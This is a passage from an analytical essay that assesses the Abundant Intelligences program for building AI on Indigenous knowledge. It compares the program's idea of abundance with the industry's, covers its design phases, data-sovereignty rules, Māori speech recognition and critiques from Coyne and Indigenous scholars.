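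This is a difficulty for the program too, since its prototypes need computers and electricity. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the tension with writers who want less computing altogether, and reply that both groups want technology to be just and sustainable. That doesn't settle how much computing would be too much.

### The abundance that AI companies promise

In his September 2025 blog post "Abundant Intelligence", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI cure cancer or give every student a personal tutor. With too little computing power, people would have to pick one, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That is 52 gigawatts a year, or about 4% of the 1,251 gigawatts that OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) gives as total US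 generating capacity.

The post is the best evidence for premise 2, because it starts from a shortage and concludes that the company must build as fast as it can. But Altman also argues that more computing is "the literal key to increasing revenue", and that other countries are building chip factories and power plants much faster than the United States. *Electrons Are Destiny* emphasises this competition, reporting that China added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024. Fear of shortage, profit and competition are all reasons for the same building programme, and the post doesn't show which of them Altman could drop and still reach his conclusion.

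A year later Elon Musk said that AI would most likely bring an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*. Altman and Musk use abundance to mean more intelligence, energy and income, while the program uses it to describe the terms on which people get things. Suppose a nation beside a data centre receives free AI and a generous monthly cheque, but had no say over the site and its wells are dropping. It would have abundance in the industry's sense but not in the program's, because its members would only be recipients. Reciprocity would make them parties to the arrangement, with duties of their own and the power to refuse.

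Producing more doesn't necessarily relieve the pressure on land and water either. Altman observed in 2025 that the cost of using AI at a given level falls about tenfold a year, and that "lower prices lead to much more use". If the resources behind each answer fall tenfold and people ask for twenty times as many answers, the total doubles. Unlike the industry's idea of abundance, the program's includes, in principle, a point at which people have enough, because of its rule about leaving some. But that point is hard to determine. Hobart (2022), in a *Review of Mapping Abundance for a Planetary Future*, asks Fujikane when, and for whom, abundance means "enough" rather than "too much".

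The two sides could agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and he makes good governance a condition of his abundance. The investor Vinod Khosla said that Musk's future will arrive "only if the politics permits" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Both men are conceding that the amount produced doesn't decide who benefits. The program, in turn, needs considerable material wealth, because people with nothing to spare find it hard to be generous. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Altman would make AI safe and then spread it widely, while the program wants communities to set the terms before anyone builds it.

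Lewis was using "abundant intelligences" in 2021, four years before Altman's post, and the program's paper also predates the post. It is unclear whether anyone in the program has since responded to the industry's use of the word. Cordes comes close to doing so in an interview with Lincoln, which The Tyee republished three days after the post. She doesn't mention Altman, but she objects that Silicon Valley builds too fast to consider how much energy its servers need and what they do to the land and water around them.

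## Building AI from Indigenous knowledge

According to Premise 4, Indigenous knowledge systems offer workable alternative foundations for AI. "Workable" could mean that communities get systems they want and can use, or that engineers elsewhere get design ideas worth copying. Abundant Intelligences aims for both, but the first is much easier to achieve.

### The six phases

Lewis and colleagues divide a pod's work into six phases, which they expect to overlap in practice.

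| Phase | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Conversations with community members and knowledge holders | Trust, and a shared account of what the community knows and wants |
| Imagine | That account, plus workshops, art and speculative design | Ideas about where computing could fit in |
| Formalize | Concepts, principles and relationships that knowledge holders identify | Machine-readable representations, and ways to enforce the community's terms of use |
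| Develop | Those representations and other data | Datasets, models and algorithms |
| Implement | Early versions, and the community's criticism of them | Tested and revised prototypes |
| Integrate | A prototype that reflects the community's priorities | A tool in everyday use, and people who can direct it |

Much of this resembles any careful design process. Formalizing is more unusual, because knowledge holders, artists and philosophers have to work out the structure of a people's knowledge so that a computer can process it. *IKTRACE* (2026), a project outside the program, is one example of what this can produce. Following priorities set by Inuit partners, its researchers built software that finds Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. The software links each document to a set of concepts through "is a" relations and prepares the results for community members to check.

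### Who controls the data

The program relies on two sets of rules, OCAP and CARE, which *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* explains. OCAP stands for the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession. CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

Suppose a pod records elders describing when to plant. Under OCAP, the community owns the recordings, keeps them on a server it controls and decides who may use them. CARE adds that the community must benefit from that use. Neither set of rules requires secrecy. Local Contexts quotes the Hawaiian scientist Rosie Alegado, who points out that people can make data accessible and still regulate it. The program also plans cultural property agreements, under which communities keep their rights, benefit directly and share executive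 decisions about how others use their knowledge.

Training a model complicates a community's control over its recordings, because the model keeps what it learned from them even if the community later deletes them. Removing one elder's contribution may require retraining the model. Possessing the recordings therefore isn't enough, and an agreement has to cover the trained model too. Lewis and colleagues say they are developing new ways to manage data for AI, but their paper doesn't explain how these would handle a request to withdraw recordings.

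### A tool for soil health

The Hawaiian pod plans to build software that advises people on caring for soil. Lewis and colleagues criticize existing farming tools for focusing on "extractive productivity". The pod's software would combine soil science with the landscape history that Hawaiian practices preserve, and would support a reciprocal relationship between people and soil.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of this needs a new foundation. Plan A yields 10 tonnes in the first year, but it wears out the soil, so each harvest is 8% smaller than the last. Plan B yields 8 tonnes every year. A tool that maximizes the next harvest picks A. A tool that maximizes the ten-year total picks B, which yields 80 tonnes compared with about 71 for A.

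That calculation used no Hawaiian knowledge. Ordinary optimization with a longer time horizon captures part of what the program means by abundance. Mainstream soil science also considers more than the next harvest. *Mid‐infrared spectroscopy and machine learning improve accessibility of Hawaiʻi soil health assessment* treats soil health as important for ecosystems as well as farming.

But the calculation doesn't determine how many years to count. Plan B only moves ahead of A in the seventh year, so a tenant with a five-year lease would still choose A. A farmer in debt who values each year's harvest a fifth less than the one before would also choose A.

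Planning over a long horizon also isn't the same as having a duty to the land. If plan A started at 20 tonnes, it would yield about 141 tonnes over ten years, and the tool would recommend it even though it wears out the soil just as fast. Plan B would need 29 years to catch up. Someone who regards the land as a relative would not accept a bigger harvest as compensation. A programmer could respect that by having the tool reject any plan that degrades the soil, which is also ordinary optimization. However, the programmer could not have derived that rule from the yield figures, and people with a claim to the land have to decide on it.

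The program's main contribution may therefore be its first three phases, which give those people a say before anyone writes code. Hawaiian knowledge could also improve the predictions, for example if it includes how a field behaved in droughts before scientists began measuring it. The pod could check this by running the tool with and without that knowledge. Formalizing the knowledge would have added nothing if the advice stayed the same, but if it changed, later soil tests could show which version was right.

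### What the pods have built

The soil tool still appears to be only a plan, and no pod seems to have published an evaluation of a working AI system. Abundant Intelligences lists prototypes as an expected outcome and schedules most technical work for later.

The nearest working tool at the Hawaiian pod's host laboratory belongs to a separate project. Hawaii Business' *High Tech Meets Hawaiian Tradition* describes a touchscreen map of coral sinkholes where Hawaiians used to grow food. Students and volunteers supply pictures and observations of an endangered plant, the ʻewahinahina, and are working out with the community how to collect and share the data. The map displays information but doesn't recommend what to plant. The laboratory already had several other prototypes when the grant began, so the program didn't produce them. University of Hawaiʻi's *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through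 Indigenous knowledge* lists a tool for teaching the Hawaiian names of native species and an immersive environment for teaching navigation.

The pods' clearest results so far are artworks. *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* (2025), at the Dr. Margaret (Marmie) Perkins Hess Gallery, presented two years of experiments by the Lethbridge pod, including virtual environments, quillwork, game design and sound works. In Hawaiʻi, Lewis and Bryan Kamaoli Kuwada founded a laboratory that runs AI workshops and a fellowship for artists. In *Local initiative seeks to bring Indigenous perspectives into the future of AI* (Bender, 2025), Lewis said that Indigenous young people had few places where anyone asked what future they wanted.

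This is what the "imagine" phase is supposed to produce, and it may be valuable regardless of what comes later. But it is not yet evidence that software can be built on Indigenous knowledge.

### Small data sets, given with consent

Lewis told Concordia University that working ethically with Indigenous communities yields "miniscule" amounts of data compared with what large companies use. He thinks this could lead to different methods, which other researchers might also find useful.

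The best test so far comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that supports the New Zealand pod. In 2018, years before the program began, it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and collected just over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Its first speech-recognition model was 86% accurate. By 2024, its models were 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English.

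These results show that a community can build a useful system from data its members chose to give, but not that small data sets produce new methods. Te Hiku Media used DeepSpeech, an open-source system from Mozilla, and later a toolkit from the chip company Nvidia. Its approach was different because it earned enough trust for about 2,500 people to contribute, and it kept control of the recordings.

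Large companies have also worked on small languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which transcribes more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than 10 characters in 100 wrong for 78% of them. That can't be compared directly with Te Hiku Media's figures, which count wrong words, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. If errors fell at random on 10% of letters, about 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same Māori recordings, including older speakers and regional accents.

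Meta's system can also learn a new language from a handful of examples, because it has been trained on so many others. So an ethic of consent isn't the only reason to do more with less data. If a universal system eventually transcribes Māori better than Te Hiku Media's does, Te Hiku Media's remaining advantage will be that Māori people decide what happens to the recordings and the model.

### Whether the knowledge survives formalizing

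Lewis and colleagues write that Indigenous knowledge "insists on retaining the complexity of lived experience". But their third phase abstracts and formalizes that knowledge, which may remove the context that gives it meaning.

A librarian interviewed for *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025) explained that one person may write down a *moʻolelo*, or Hawaiian story, but that it includes where the story originated and who passed it on. A catalogue with a single field for the author has no place for that history. A programmer can add more fields, but the software still couldn't use them to determine whether a story is right for a particular listener on a particular day.

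*CultivAgents* (2026) found a similar problem in a gardening assistant built from several AI agents. The assistant did better on well-documented farming regions, while its advice on Hawaiʻi was basic and at times "culturally flattened". Its designers recommend connecting general advice with local experts. A soil tool could likewise report that organic matter is falling and name the family who knows the field. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because software can be useful to the people who hold a body of knowledge without containing that knowledge itself. But it gives up some of the program's ambition, since such a tool would support Indigenous knowledge rather than be built from it.

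Lewis and colleagues accept that the gap may be too wide to bridge, but think trying is worthwhile, partly because it would reveal the limits. Even if they can't bridge it, they expect to have trained more Indigenous researchers and developed new models for data sovereignty, which would be good results but would not make premise 4 true.

### Whether the knowledge is science

In November 2026 the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne attacked an article on AI and Indigenous science that Yvette Running Horse Collin, an Oglala Lakota scholar, had published in *Science*. In *Is indigenous science really science?*, Coyne (2026) argues that there is only one science, which he distinguishes from "folk assertions", and that an assertion becomes knowledge when someone tests it with modern methods. He accepts that Polynesians learned to navigate by trial and error, and that willow bark and cinchona led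 to important medicines. But he cites a US research programme that spent $2.5 billion testing alternative remedies and found that almost none worked.

The objection affects some kinds of Indigenous knowledge much more than others. Practical claims, such as which crops restore a field, can be tested, and Coyne is right that they should be before a soil tool relies on them. Indigenous scientists already do such tests. University of Arizona's *Braiding knowledge* (2026) describes Marco Hatch, a marine ecologist and member of the Samish Indian Nation, who surveys clams in the terraced beaches that coastal peoples built. Coyne's rule is still too strict, because a navigator who reliably found distant islands knew the way before any scientist checked. His evidence about remedies such as shark cartilage and glucosamine is also a poor guide to land management practices that a community has adjusted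 to one valley over generations.

Coyne (2024), in *The periodical Science touts Indigenous science*, objects that Māori knowledge mixes practical findings with morality and guides for living. That is a fair reason not to teach all of it as science, but its values can still inform AI design. Every AI tool for managing soil needs a goal, and no experiment can decide whether to plan for five years or fifty.

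Coyne's objection is strongest when applied to cosmology. He gives the example of *mauri*, a life force in Māori thought. If a tool used *mauri* to predict crop yields and the predictions failed, its designers should drop those predictions. But a community could still use the idea to decide which land to leave alone, and outsiders could respect that decision without sharing the belief behind it. The program would be easier to defend if it told its engineers whether each piece of knowledge was meant for making predictions or for guiding a community's decisions.

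### Whether to build AI at all

Some Indigenous critics object to the technology itself. Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. This objection would not apply to a system trained only on data that people chose to give, but such a system would be hard to build. Few small languages have enough text to train a capable chatbot from scratch, so a developer would probably start from a large company's model. A pod that did so would benefit from whatever that company had taken, even if the pod's own agreements were careful.

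Running Horse Collin goes further in the passages that Coyne quotes, arguing that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework". She says that much Indigenous knowledge isn't in the texts that AI learns from, that translating it into Western terms loses how its concepts work together, and that AI treats Western science as the standard for judging everything else. Her main reason is that Lakota research must begin with the ethical purpose of preserving all life, so there is no "right answer" until people have agreed on what the question is for. Afraid of Bear and Running Horse Collin similarly describe Lakota science as a communal effort whose goals include sustainability and ecological balance.

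More data could fill some gaps in coverage, and developers could judge a system by a community's own standards. Data can't supply a purpose, but people can agree on one before they build anything, which is roughly what the "understand" and "imagine" phases are for. Her conclusion is also about AI in its current form, which Lewis and colleagues want to change, so they could accept most of her argument and still continue their work.

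Lewis responds to the case for refusing AI by calling on Indigenous people to build a separate table. The paper adds that staying away "further feeds the power of the existing elites". This is a good reason for some Indigenous people to develop the skills, but it doesn't show that any particular nation should take part. A nation might reasonably prefer that its elders spend their time teaching children, and its refusal wouldn't prevent other nations from building AI.

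A community can also refuse some uses of AI and want others. The Hawaiian educators in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* still ranked what they would want from an AI tool, and put lesson plans and good Hawaiian-language support near the top. Consent is meaningful only if a pod can end a project because the community says no. The six phases include no explicit point for that decision, though the planned agreements on shared control could provide one.

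### Many local systems

In 2022 Lewis told The Good Robot that good technology is "responsive to local conditions". He said that technology designed for hundreds of millions of users has overwritten much that matters to local communities, though he granted that people have also benefited greatly from it. The program instead proposes many systems, each controlled by the people who use it.

Some Indigenous nations already work this way without the program. According to UBC's *AI Reflections* (2025), the Cherokee Nation wrote a questionnaire for any company that wants to supply it with AI, and developed a legal agent and a portal for tribal services. Its chief information officer said that a tool that compromises Cherokee values "doesn't belong in our Nation's systems". The Nation needed only the authority to turn a supplier away to apply that test, not a new theory of intelligence.

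Local data can also prevent ordinary errors. Pursuit's *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* reports that an eye-screening tool trained only on data from Chinese clinics gave many Aboriginal patients in Australia false positives. But better data might have fixed that even without local control or a different epistemology.

Cost is a serious obstacle to having many systems. The program's main grant comes to almost a million Canadian dollars per pod per year if divided evenly among four pods over six years. Much of that pays for research that later communities wouldn't need to repeat, but few could afford even a fraction of it. Most would probably share a general model and control only their own data, rules and tests. They would then depend on a supplier that could raise the model's price or withdraw it.

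Procedures could spread most easily. Any hospital or town could adapt the Cherokee questionnaire or an agreement that covers trained models. *A Guide to Constructing Indigenous Statistical Spaces for Prevention Science Research* describes a process in which researchers examine their own position, choose a theory and check what the data leave out before they build a model. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) notes that standard fairness checks may ignore how a community defines bias. Developers anywhere could start by asking the community for its definition.

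The knowledge itself is much harder to transfer to other settings. In Mongabay (2026), a Navajo woman named Horseherder says that Indigenous knowledge is not data to be harvested, and that even within her own community, people in high deserts and river valleys have different local knowledge. A story that belongs to one family also does not become public just because it would improve a model.

Technical methods could spread without the ethics that guided their development. If a pod discovered how to build a good speech recognizer from 30 hours of recordings, it would be more practical for communities to collect enough recordings with consent, but it would also be easier for a company to take enough without asking.
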